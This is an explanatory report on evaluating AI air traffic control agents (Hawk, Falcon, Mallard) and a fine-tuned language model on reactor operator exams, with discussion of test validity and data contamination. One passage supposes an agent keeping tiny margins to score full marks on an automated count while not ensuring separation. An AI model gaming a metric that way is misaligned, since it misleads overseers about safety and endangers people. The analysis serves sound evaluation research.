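Aircraft in the MBT exercises instead follow a copy of the flight model in the college's own simulator. To check the copy, the team took records of trainees' exercises, gave BluebirdDT the same instructions at the same times, and measured how far its aircraft strayed from the originals. Instructors suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles laterally and 500 feet vertically, below which an error was unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. Each limit is half the separation minimum, which makes sense because two aircraft that were both off by that much in opposite directions would have a combined error equal to the full minimum.

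The average error was well inside both limits in all 31 practice exercises. In the three examinations, 100, 97.9 and 92.1 per cent of aircraft stayed within the limits, and the mean errors were no more than 0.26 nautical miles and 37 feet. The examination with the smallest mean lateral error also had the most aircraft outside the limits, so the averages don't show that a few flights were copied badly. The team inspected those flights by hand to confirm that they had not created or removed a conflict. The figures exclude aircraft that had received instructions BluebirdDT doesn't support.

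This is good evidence that agents and trainees face nearly the same traffic problems, but not that the exercises resemble real flying. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, explain that the comparison is with the college's flight model, which has none of the uncertainty of real flights. They don't yet claim to have shown that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses. When flights are this predictable, an agent could leave very small margins and still never let two aircraft get too close. That agent would get full marks from an automated count of losses of separation, but not from an instructor who checks whether separation was ensured.

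The twin could also support teamwork tests that MBT leaves out. Controllers can take over individual aircraft from an agent or work the sector next to it. In an early trial that Karp and Iannotta describe, an agent handled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while controllers worked the sector above. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance.

### Using the twin to assess recruits

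NATS has begun to use the same technology to select people. In January, NATS (2026) announced BLADE, a recruitment platform based on the Bluebird twin. It had first used the platform in autumn 2025 to assess applicants for controller training. Candidates handle simulated traffic, and the platform measures safety, efficiency and how much of the task they complete. Recruiters can also assess candidates' situational awareness and their communication, which MBT does not grade.

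BLADE could show whether people who do well in the twin go on to become good controllers, which is evidence that MBT lacks. The head of the college says NATS plans to follow the recruits through their training. NATS expects the results to become clearer only when the first group has finished at the college and started operational work.

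## How did the agents do, and why did they fail on safety?

Project Bluebird has tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon, in the MBT examination, and neither has passed. Both failed on safety. The assessors' comments record no loss of separation by either agent, but the agents did not always ensure that aircraft would stay far enough apart if they received no further instructions.

### Hawk and Falcon

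Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers, discussing practice runs with instructors and studying the training material. The rules form a decision tree, a series of questions about the traffic in which each answer leads to another question or to an instruction. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten each flight's path and reduce the time it spends below its cruising level. Hawk plans only the next clearance, according to *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), a study in which controllers watched both agents at work.

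Falcon plans each flight's whole path through the sector as a series of waypoints, each with a height. When a flight enters, Falcon finds its most efficient path, then identifies the aircraft in the way and any aircraft in the way of those. It optimises the paths of the whole group together.

For this, Falcon uses an algorithm called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It generates a batch of random plans around its current best guess, scores them, and moves the guess towards the best-scoring ones. It also learns which changes work well together, such as moving two waypoints the same way, and tries more of them in the next batch. Planning for a large group can take a lot of computing. For example, ten aircraft with four waypoints each give the algorithm 120 numbers to adjust, because each waypoint has two map coordinates and a height.

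### The grades

Both agents took the three half-hour exercises in January 2025. Hawk's developers then revised it and entered it again in August. These were the assessors' overall grades:

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
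| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

The January results were a little better than they look in the table. Both agents scored above the lowest grade in every competency, and Hawk did better than Falcon at controlling because its rules came from people who control traffic. Falcon got full marks for coordination. Carvell and colleagues explain that its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint, so Falcon could not violate them to get a shorter route.

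Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's August result as "close to a passing grade". It is close by number of competencies, since Hawk was satisfactory in three out of four. But safety is the core of the job, and Hawk's overall safety grade had not changed after seven months of work.

### Keeping aircraft apart without ensuring it

Falcon's assessor found no losses of separation but "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". Hawk's assessor also wrote that separation had held, but listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Carvell and colleagues don't say whether the comment on Hawk dates from January or August. If it covers all three exercises, Hawk made a safety error about every 13 minutes.

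To see what counts as an error, suppose that two jets are on crossing routes, each flying at 480 knots and five minutes from the crossing point. Flight A is heading north-east (045 degrees) at 31,000 feet and must leave the sector at 33,000. Flight B is heading south-east (135 degrees) and is already at 33,000. Here are three ways of getting flight A up to its exit height:

| First instruction | Second instruction | If the second never arrives |
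|---|---|---|
| A climbs to 33,000 feet | B turns right 20 degrees, to heading 155 | Both reach the crossing point at 33,000 feet |
| B turns right 20 degrees, to heading 155 | A climbs to 33,000 feet | They pass nearly 10 nautical miles apart, and A leaves 2,000 feet too low |
| A climbs to 32,000 feet | A climbs to 33,000 feet after the crossing | They cross 1,000 feet apart, and A leaves 1,000 feet too low |

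The distances come from geometry. If two aircraft are on a collision course at equal speeds and one turns by an angle θ, they will pass *D* × sin(θ/2) apart, where *D* is the distance between them at the turn. This ignores wind and the time the turn takes. Flights A and B start 56.6 nautical miles apart, so if one immediately turns 20 degrees, they will pass 9.8 nautical miles apart.

In the first row, the controller clears A to climb and means to turn B a minute later. If the turn comes on time, the aircraft pass 7.9 miles apart and nobody watching the distances would see anything wrong. If it comes after two and a half minutes, they pass 4.9 miles apart, which is a loss of separation. In the second row, the controller turns B first and then clears A to climb, which keeps the aircraft safe at every stage. If the controller then misses the climb instruction, the only result is a wrong exit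 height, which the next controller can correct.

Hawk's one unsafe clearance seems to fit the first row, because the assessor noted that Hawk applied headings "retrospective[ly]", after giving the clearance that needed them.

This rule makes sense even for software, which doesn't get distracted and forget the turn, because it also protects against a blocked radio frequency, a pilot who mishears, or a wind that differs from the forecast. MBT leaves out the radio, so an agent can have habits that cause no trouble in MBT but would be dangerous in a real sector.

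The stricter standard also gives examiners far more evidence. They learn very little from ninety minutes without a loss of separation, because an agent that averaged two losses an hour would still have a 5 per cent chance of having none in that time. They can identify a recurring fault from six failures to ensure separation in the same period, long before it puts two aircraft too close together.

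### How the examiners' comments changed Hawk

In January, the assessor found that three aircraft in two of the exercises had not reached their agreed exit heights. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors above, and Hawk had not tried to make it circle while it descended. The developers changed Hawk to give more priority to reaching exit heights efficiently. In August, every aircraft left at the right height.

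The comments on planning were less specific. Hawk seemed to detect conflicting traffic, but it dealt with each conflict using a short-term plan, and the assessor wasn't always convinced that its plans accounted for "the bigger picture". The developers made Hawk identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position before they needed to climb or descend. The August assessor saw Hawk position aircraft early, or hold them at a safe initial height until it had confirmed that another height was safe.

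Holding an aircraft at a safe initial height, the method in the third row of the example, is a technique the college teaches. Hawk used it often enough to earn a satisfactory grade for planning, but not reliably enough to pass on safety. It earned the planning grade without having a plan beyond its next clearance, because an instructor can judge planning only from the instructions an agent gives, and a good set of rules can produce instructions that look planned.

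Both rounds probably used the same exercises, so some of this improvement may reflect familiarity with them. But the developers also had specific comments to work from, such as "no attempt to orbit this aircraft".

Controllers who watched the agents in the study by Procter and colleagues still found plenty to criticise. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk to a slower one ahead, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots and would take 25 minutes to shrink by 5 nautical miles. Hawk also kept another flight on a heading when the flight could have resumed its own route, which the controllers called "over controlling". These sessions were not MBT examinations and produced no grades, but they suggest that wider safety margins alone would not fix Hawk, because it can be too cautious about one pair of aircraft and not cautious enough about another.

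### Why Falcon's efficient routes looked wrong

Instructors marked Falcon down on controlling because it tended to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. For example, a controller would normally treat five flights on the same route much alike. An optimiser might give them five different headings because each saves a fraction of a mile, but a person watching the display then has five separate paths to check.

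*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with optimisers. Controllers expect standard flows of traffic and tidy headings. It is easy to give an optimiser the sector boundary, but very hard to put a controller's sense of tidiness into a formula. The resulting paths can look erratic and be difficult to put into the standard phrases controllers use on the radio.

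The same tendency may help to explain Falcon's safety grade, though Carvell and colleagues don't give the margins it left. The most efficient plan that satisfies a limit often only just satisfies it. In the example above, if flight B turns first, just over 10 degrees is enough to keep the aircraft 5 miles apart. Turning B further would lengthen its route, so an optimiser that has to meet only the 5-mile minimum wouldn't do it, whereas a controller would choose 20 degrees and accept the longer route. Developers could require a wider margin, but they would also have to make the optimiser check what happens if its later instructions never arrive.

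NATS has also attributed one agent's failure to a limit on how far ahead it could plan in real time. Cannon told CANSO that the agent responded quickly but failed because it sometimes struggled with "long-term planning and teamwork". He blamed a lack of processing power rather than the agent's method, and said the team would improve the code and re-enter the agent later in 2025.

Cannon doesn't name the agent, but he probably meant Falcon, because Hawk has no long plan to shorten. The reference to teamwork fits Falcon less well, because coordination was the only competency in which it was satisfactory. The only published retest is also Hawk's. If he did mean Falcon, his explanation could account for the planning grade, but it is less convincing on safety, because more processing power would let Falcon plan further ahead without changing what it treats as a safe plan.

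### Later agents

By January 2026, the project had five mature agents, according to Pepper and colleagues. Only Hawk and Falcon have published MBT grades.

The Future Capabilities Agent, which Kent and colleagues call Mallard, comes closest to addressing the safety failure. Like Hawk, it uses rules drawn from controllers' expertise, but it tests each plan in the digital twin before giving an instruction. It simulates up to an hour of traffic with different winds and slow pilots. It also simulates 15 minutes in which radio contact fails and the aircraft receive no further instructions. The radio-failure test closely matches the definition of ensured separation, and Mallard would reject the first row of the example because the aircraft would meet at the crossing point.

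Mallard handles the earliest conflict first, trying a ranked list of remedies such as moving both aircraft sideways or sending one lower. After each change, it simulates the whole sector again to check for new conflicts. If the change has caused one, Mallard tries to solve that too, up to three changes deep, and then backs up and tries the next remedy on the list. With six remedies to choose from each time, there would be at most 216 combinations of three. If none works, Mallard sends the two aircraft to unoccupied heights and alerts a controller, which its developers count as a failure.

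The search is manageable because Mallard is designed for airspace with fixed, satellite-guided lanes. The lanes are 7 nautical miles apart and aircraft stay within a mile of their own lane, so two aircraft flying side by side are never closer than 5 miles. If the radio fails, an aircraft keeps following its lane, whereas one on a controller's heading may fly out of the sector. But the fixed lanes also make Mallard's task easier than the one Hawk and Falcon faced, and Kent and colleagues say they would not use the present design where aircraft need to leave the lanes, for example to avoid bad weather.

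Controllers who reviewed Mallard's logic found it broadly familiar, and Mallard has resolved conflicts in a few of the MBT scenarios. It has not yet taken the full examination. Kent and colleagues say the examination will assess safety, planning, coordination and interpretability, but MBT's fourth competency is controlling, not interpretability. Hawk and Falcon both failed controlling at their first attempt, so a result that left it out could not be compared with theirs.

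The reinforcement learning agents are at a much earlier stage. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained to guide one or two aircraft through a simple artificial sector. An agent could turn an aircraft left or right by 10 degrees at a time, and the software combined consecutive turns into one instruction, such as "turn right 70 degrees". Other agents learned to make aircraft climb and descend, but none combined this with avoiding another aircraft.

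The researchers criticise an earlier and otherwise realistic system by another team because its training penalised only actual losses of separation. An agent trained like that has no reason to avoid the first row of the example, provided that it always remembers the turn. Their own agent receives a penalty at every step, based on how close the two aircraft would come if they held their present courses:

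penalty = (1 − *d*/150) × exp(−(*m*/5)²)

Here *d* is the current distance between the aircraft and *m* is the predicted closest distance, both in nautical miles. Two aircraft 60 miles apart incur a penalty of 0.6 if they are on course to collide, but only about 0.01 if they are on course to pass 10 miles apart. The agent therefore does best by putting both aircraft on safe courses early and leaving them there, which is close to what the instructors want.

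After about 60 hours of training, the agent lost separation in one of 100 test runs. A comparison agent that could directly choose turns of up to 90 degrees lost it in nine. One in 100 is a poor record with only two aircraft to manage. The first agent also gave an average of 81 instructions per half-hour run, or about 40 per aircraft, although its developers had defined success as fewer than 30. A similar agent that did not have to avoid conflicts needed only seven instructions for both aircraft.

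Neither of these reinforcement learning agents has a reported MBT grade. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* refers to one that has passed, but only in the case study's imagined near-future trial.

### The live shadow trial

Karp and Iannotta describe Project Bluebird's plan to go beyond examination exercises in 2026 with what the project called "shadow mode live trials". An agent would receive live data on traffic over England and Wales and control a simulated copy of it in the digital twin, while controllers at the Swanwick centre handled the real aircraft. The researchers would then compare the two. Data would flow only out of the operations room, so the agent could not affect a real flight.

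At least part of the equipment exists. Pepper and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the twin could already reproduce current traffic from a live feed. In March, NATS published an update on the project that covered its awards and general aims but did not mention a shadow trial. There appears to be no public report of the trial as of early December, so it is unclear whether it has taken place, and there are no results to compare with the examination grades.

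Even when results appear, the researchers won't be able to compare the agent and the controllers flight by flight for long. Once the agent turns an aircraft that the real controller left alone, the simulated traffic differs from the real traffic, and the agent and the controller are making every later decision in different situations. Aircraft outside the agent's sector would also keep following their real paths, whatever the agent did. The researchers could still compare totals, such as the number of instructions or the distance flown, but they would again need instructors to watch the agent to find out whether it had ensured separation.

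## What does it show when a language model sits the reactor operators' paper?

Project Bluebird's agents had to control simulated aircraft, but the closest reactor study tests only written knowledge. In July 2026, Hwang and colleagues gave Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter language model that anyone can download, 14 past GFE papers. Using the NRC's pass mark of 80 per cent, without rounding up, they found that the model failed every paper at first and passed eight after further training and with handbooks to consult.

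The papers are the complete set from the March sittings between 2015 and 2021, seven for pressurised water reactors and seven for boiling water reactors. Each had 50 questions with four options, but the public copies of three papers are missing one question each, which leaves 697. A candidate still needs 40 correct answers on those three papers, because 39 out of 49 is 79.6 per cent, just below the 80 per cent pass mark.

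### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Hwang and colleagues took 3,577 questions from the NRC's public banks. They gave each question and its correct answer to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote a step-by-step explanation of why the answer was right. They then trained Gemma to reproduce these explanations, adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

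Retrieval adds reference text to the prompt without changing the model. For each question, a search program looked through seven volumes of US Department of Energy handbooks for passages that shared words with the question, giving rare words more weight, and put the four best matches before the question. The researchers split the handbooks in two ways, into overlapping pieces of 1,000 characters and into whole sections.

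| Training | Handbook passages | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 51.94% | 0 |
| None | Fixed length | 62.27% | 0 |
| None | Whole sections | 64.56% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 75.61% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed length | 79.77% | 8 |
| Fine-tuned | Whole sections | 77.62% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages attached | Fixed length | 77.47% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages attached | Whole sections | 75.47% | 4 |

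Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which added 24 percentage points without any handbook, whereas retrieval added at most 13 to the original model. Attaching passages to the training questions made the results slightly worse. The researchers suspect this happened because Gemini had written its explanations from a different set of passages, so Gemma learned to assert things that its own passages did not support.

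About a fifth of the questions include a figure, and the original model got 71 per cent of those right but only 47 per cent of the rest. In the best version, fine-tuning raised the score on text-only questions to 83 per cent but lowered the score on those with figures to 68 per cent. The two groups cover different topics, so the comparison is rough. Still, if the original model had simply lacked nuclear knowledge, it should not have done so much better on the questions with figures. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may have come from learning to work through a written question before answering, rather than from learning about reactors.

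### What a pass mark of 80 per cent measures

It may seem strange that a model with an average just below the pass mark passed more than half the papers, but this is about what chance would produce. Suppose a candidate answers each question correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of at least 40 correct answers out of 50 is

P = Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(50 − *k*), summed from *k* = 40 to *k* = 50,

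where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from 50. This comes to about 58 per cent. It is more than half because exactly 40 correct answers, which has a 14 per cent chance, counts as a pass. On a 49-question paper the chance of passing falls to 47 per cent. Over all 14 papers, this candidate would pass about eight on average, and any number from six to ten would be unremarkable.

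The chance of passing rises steeply around the pass mark:

| Chance of getting a question right | Chance of passing a 50-question paper | Average passes in 14 such papers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 26% | 3.7 |
| 80% | 58% | 8.2 |
| 85% | 88% | 12.3 |
| 90% | 99% | 13.9 |

Adding fixed-length passages to the fine-tuned model doubled the number of papers it passed from four to eight, but raised its share of correct answers by only 4 percentage points. To pass nearly every time, a model would need to answer about 90 per cent of questions correctly. At 85 per cent, it would still fail at least one of the 14 papers about five times in six.

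Guessing also raises scores. A candidate who knows 73 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will average about 80 per cent.

### Papers passed or questions answered

Hwang and colleagues count how many exam papers the model passed because the NRC never averaged a candidate's marks over several sittings. They also found that the average could mislead. The best version of the model passed five of the seven papers on boiling water reactors and only three of the seven on pressurised water reactors, even though its average score was slightly lower on boiling water reactors (79.31 per cent against 80.23). One bad boiling-water paper, with 34 correct answers out of 50, had pulled that average down.

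Counting passes follows the regulator's rule but discards a lot of information, because 39 correct answers count the same as 34. Three of the eight passes had exactly 40 correct answers and two of the six failures had 39, so changing one answer on each of those five papers could have produced anywhere from five to ten passes. The average over 697 questions is the better measure for comparing two models, though it also has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

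The number of sittings passed is a better measure of whether anyone could rely on this model to pass, and it is too low for that. Hwang and colleagues say that a person who passed eight sittings in 14 "would not be described as reliably qualified". Eight probably overstates the model's ability a little, since it is the result for the best of five fine-tuned versions and the others passed four or five. The researchers trained each version only once, and they acknowledge a second run could differ by enough to change the versions' ranking.

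### Had the model seen the questions before?

The NRC drew most of each paper from the same public banks that supplied the training questions. To stop the model from memorising answers, Hwang and colleagues removed 711 bank questions whose wording matched a question on one of the papers, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. This filter would have missed a question with one word or number changed.

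The researchers therefore looked again at the 124 exam questions that had no exact match in the banks. On a measure of shared letter sequences that runs from 0 to 1, 93 of these scored above 0.75 against some training question, and some pairs were nearly identical. When they dropped all 93 from the marking, the average rose only from 79.77 to 79.80 per cent and the number of passes rose from eight to nine, so near-copies of those questions did not inflate the result.

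The check did not cover the other 573 questions. The researchers had removed exact copies of these from the training set, but a question bank can contain several versions of the same question, so other versions may have remained. The papers could also have been in Gemma's original training data, since the NRC publishes them, although its first score of 52 per cent suggests that it had not memorised many.

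In one respect, the model faced a harder test than human candidates, who were free to study the exact bank questions.

The training questions may also have had gaps. On the March 2015 boiling-water paper, the original model was only 4 points below its usual score, but the best fine-tuned version was 11 points below. Hwang and colleagues infer that the training set had too little on some of that paper's topics, and warn that an assistant with such a gap would sound just as confident. The warning is sensible, but the evidence for this particular gap is weak, because a 50-question paper has a margin of error of about 11 points and this was the model's worst paper of the 14.

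### How would larger models do?

Gemma 4 is a small model by current standards. Hwang and colleagues chose one that a power company could run on a single workstation, because many companies may not send plant documents to an outside server. The leading commercial models appear to have no published GFE scores. They would probably pass most of the papers, given how close a small model came after modest training.

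The nearest substitute is *NuclearQAv2*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory study (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) that tested nine models on 1,239 questions based on one nuclear engineering textbook. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120B, came first with 79.2 per cent right, while the company's GPT-5.4 got 78.9 and GPT-5.2 got 78.4. These scores can't be compared with Gemma's, though they are very similar, because the tests are different. Both GPT-5 models are well behind the best available in December 2026.

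The Los Alamos scores probably understate what the models could do. Their instructions were to give only the answer, without working, even for calculations that take several steps. On the 750 true-or-false and yes-or-no questions, the four best models all scored between 79 and 80 per cent. Different models probably levelled off so close together because some of the questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. An older language model wrote some of those questions, though Yuchi and colleagues screened its output by hand.

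Older results are a poor guide to current models. Roemer, Li and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence model GPT4 narrowly fails simulated radiological protection exam*, found that GPT-4, now several generations old, scored 61.7 per cent on mock questions for a radiation-protection certificate, below the pass mark of 67.

The multiple-choice format matters more than the age of the model. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, had 94 experts write and review questions about electricity systems. GPT-5 came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second, but according to E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, both earned only B-minus grades on the easiest multiple-choice questions and did much worse on hard questions without options. EPRI Journal describes answers to open-ended versions of the questions as materially less reliable. An operator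 who has to explain a falling water level doesn't get four explanations to choose from, so a GFE score probably overstates how useful a model would be in a control room.

### What the paper leaves out

The GFE covers only general theory. The NRC tested plant-specific rules, emergency procedures and performance on the simulator separately.

A written question also describes the plant's condition, and the candidate has to work out what follows. At Three Mile Island, the operators had to infer the condition from conflicting readings, and a model that can correctly state the pressure at which water boils could still fail to do that.

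Hwang and colleagues recommend their best version only as an assistant that finds and cross-checks reference material for a licensed operator, because it still gets about one question in five wrong. That conclusion is suitably modest, but the score supports slightly less. A correct answer earned full credit even if the model's explanation was false, and an operator using the assistant would be reading that explanation.

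### Language models in simulated plants

Several groups have gone beyond written questions by connecting language models to simulated plants or operating procedures. None appears to have used the NRC's operating test, and their own tests vary widely in realism.

In *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o plan the response to emergencies such as a burst steam pipe. The software first identified the type of fault, then listed in order the safety systems that had to work, and then recommended actions. It kept a record of its past successes and mistakes and consulted those most similar to the current emergency. The plant was a simplified model built with a toolkit for making video games.

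The paper reports accuracy of "up to 100 %", based on GPT-4o getting all three test cases right on the first task. A model that was right only 37 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of the same result. On the other two tasks, GPT-4o got six of seven cases right. Recommending actions should have been the hardest part, but GPT-4o sometimes stopped partway through a long answer, so the researchers graded only the first step. In an emergency, that step is often to confirm the alarm or shut down the reactor, which a crew needs little help to do.

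*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rig at Texas A&M University with three connected loops of pipes and electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. A language model reads the sensor data and a digital twin's predictions, then gives the operator advice in plain English. Real pumps and noisy sensors make this a better test than a drawing of a plant. But the heaters produce only 15.7 kilowatts, about a two-hundred-thousandth of the heat from a large power reactor, and there is no chain reaction to control.

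The most realistic control room of the group is at Tsinghua University, where *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used a full-scope simulator of a gas-cooled reactor. Its operators work through screens instead of panels of switches. The NuHF-Claw software links each step of a written procedure to the buttons that carry it out. A simulated operator estimates how long the step will take, and a language model estimates the chance of a human error. A "safety gate" combines the two estimates. If the risk is low, the software may help the operator move between screens, but if it is high, the software may only suggest an action, which a person has to approve.

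The designers estimate time by a standard method, assuming that the logarithm of the time needed is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.28. If the typical crew needs 10 minutes for a task and has 15, the chance of running out of time is about 7 per cent. This is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds ln(15/10)/0.28, or 1.45. With 20 minutes available, the chance falls below 1 per cent.

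The trial was small. The paper says that three graduate students took part for 20 to 40 minutes each, at most two hours in total, yet it reports about three hours of data and later mentions six participants. They carried out shutdown procedures under time pressure. The predicted times matched the recorded ones, and the workload estimates agreed with the participants' questionnaires. This is some evidence for the simulated operator but little evidence about the assistant, because the paper reports no comparison of people working with and without it, and no count of bad suggestions that the gate stopped. Another drawback is that the gate asks for human approval when it rates the operator as overloaded, which gives that person one more decision to make.

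Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute are working on agents that carry out procedures themselves. One of their early agents turned an operator's plain-language request into steps on a reactor simulator. It did nothing until asked, so it could not warn of a fault, and it barely checked whether its actions had worked. *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) adds two checks before any action and lets the agent rearrange a procedure as conditions change. Park, McComb and colleagues (2026) turn the text of a procedure into a graph, so an agent can choose only a next step that the procedure allows. This should prevent invented steps, but the agent could still misread the plant and take a permitted step at the wrong time.

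A much smaller model can also learn to control a simulated reactor directly. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) describes a language model with 360 million parameters, about a ninetieth of Gemma's size, trained on up to 100,000 artificial control scenarios. In the simulator, it used a single control strategy 95 per cent of the time. That strategy may be best in most cases, but an NRC examiner would want to see how the model performs in the other 5 per cent, because some tasks in the operating test rule out the usual method.

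Language models can also play the operators. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) uses several to simulate a control-room crew, including how junior staff may keep quiet when a superior is wrong. The researchers replayed two real accidents and checked whether the crews' behaviour was plausible. The pass rate was 43.5 per cent for Three Mile Island and 52.6 per cent for Chernobyl. Simulated crews would be a cheap way to try out an agent before involving licensed operators, but these pass rates are too low for them to replace people yet.

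## Does a pass mean for a machine what it means for a person?

An examiner who passes a trainee has watched a few hours of simulated work and draws a conclusion about years of real work. The examiner assumes that the grades fairly record what the trainee did, that the trainee would do about as well on similar exercises, and that people who do well on such exercises also do well with live traffic. Testing specialists call the last assumption extrapolation. A test is valid to the extent that evidence supports all three assumptions, and evidence from human trainees may not apply to an AI agent.

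Even for people, researchers have only partly established the link between examination results and later performance. Examiners also make assumptions about human candidates that they cannot make about an agent. They assume that a candidate perceives the world as other people do, has common sense, and has not rehearsed the test thousands of times. They also assume that a candidate who is good at the tested skills is probably good at related ones.

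### Common sense

Professional exams don't test for mistakes that hardly any human candidate would make. Hwang and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 passed the American bar exam at about the 90th percentile of human candidates. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue against giving human tests to AI and mention three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing court cases that AI had invented. The lawyers may have used a different model, and GPT-4's result may fairly measure its legal knowledge. But bar examiners have had little reason to check whether candidates invent cases, so a pass is no evidence that a model won't invent them.

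If a radar fault made an aircraft's symbol jump 30 miles and back, a trainee would know that no aircraft can do that, but an agent might turn three other aircraft to avoid it. MBT probably wouldn't reveal this problem, because its designers left out even the routine check that an arriving aircraft's displayed height is correct.

Sühr and colleagues describe the general requirement as measurement invariance:

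F(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = F(*X* | ξ = *y*)

Here *X* is the score, ξ is the underlying ability, *g* is the candidate's group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation holds if equally able candidates have the same distribution of scores whichever group they come from. If it doesn't hold, the same score can reflect one level of ability in a person and another in an agent.

A model can score like a typical person on a personality questionnaire while contradicting itself. These questionnaires ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5, and some statements count in reverse. Agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the extraversion score, and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 4 to both gets a 4 and, after the reversal, a 2, so its average is 3, which looks like a typical person's. Sühr and colleagues report this pattern in models trained to follow instructions. They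 also cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, in which models' scores on human scales for sexism, racism and morality did not predict how the models behaved in other tasks.

An air traffic exercise is less exposed to this problem because it is a sample of the work itself. Two aircraft 3 miles apart at the same height are too close, whether a person or a machine put them there. The problem returns when the assessor infers how the candidate would handle traffic that the exercise did not contain. Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees, but their agreement doesn't show that a good grade predicts the same things about both. To find out, researchers would need grades for many agents and a record of how those agents did afterwards, but grades have been published for only two agents.

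### Skills that come apart

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is partly why examiners can learn so much from a small sample of tasks. Language models' scores on different tests are also correlated, but perhaps for a different reason. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed public leaderboard results with the method psychologists use to find the abilities behind test scores. The dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size, and an analysis that separated size from ability fitted the results better.

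If size explains much of the correlation, comparing many models reveals little about what happens when developers improve one of them. In the reactor study, fine-tuning greatly improved Gemma's score on text-only questions but not on those with figures. A student who had learned that much reactor theory would surely have improved on both. Hwang and colleagues had trained only the part of the model that handles language, not the part that processes images.

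Hawk's skills could also improve separately, since its developers raised three of its competency grades without changing its overall grade for safety. An examiner therefore can't assume that an agent has one skill because it has the others that normally accompany it in people. Each skill needs its own test, so a fair examination for an agent would be longer than the human one.

### Rehearsing the test

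Hawk probably took the same three exercises twice, and Gemma trained on questions from the banks that supplied most of its exam. To separate ability from recall, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends rewording established test items and comparing scores on parallel versions. This matters because, as Kearns notes, paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can drastically shift a model's score.

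Air traffic examiners could do something similar by rotating the sector, changing the call signs and delaying some arrivals by a minute. An agent that can really separate crossing traffic should do about as well on every version. This kind of test is easier to run on software than on people, because testers can reset an agent before each version, while a trainee who took 100 versions would keep learning from them.

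They should expect some scores to move. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image recognition tests, the models stayed in much the same order, but their accuracy often changed a lot. Sühr and colleagues take this as support for using tests to rank models, and as a warning against relying on the score itself. Because a pass depends on the score, a new set of exercises could turn an agent's pass into a fail even if it still ranked ahead of another agent.

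### An hour and a half without a failure

Suppose an agent gets through the three half-hour MBT exercises without a failure, however the examiner defines one. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

λ = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

After 1.5 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is about two an hour. To show that an agent fails no more than once in 100,000 hours, testers would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous operation. Examination exercises contain more conflicts than ordinary traffic, so each examination hour may count as several ordinary hours. But even if each counted as 100, the 1.5 hours would count as only 150.

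The official target is stricter still. EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) set the highest tolerable rate of accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes at 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or one in about 65 million flight hours. For a sector with ten aircraft at a time, that is one accident in about 6.5 million hours of operation. *Quantitative Safety Levels*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes how European states and service providers use the EUROCONTROL figure to set their own targets.

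| Claim, at 95% confidence | Faultless hours needed | One sector in real time | One computer at 50 times real speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 failures an hour | 1.5 | 1.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| At most 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 2.5 days |
| At most 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 8 months |
| At most 1 accident in 6.5 million sector hours | 19 million | 2,200 years | 44 years |

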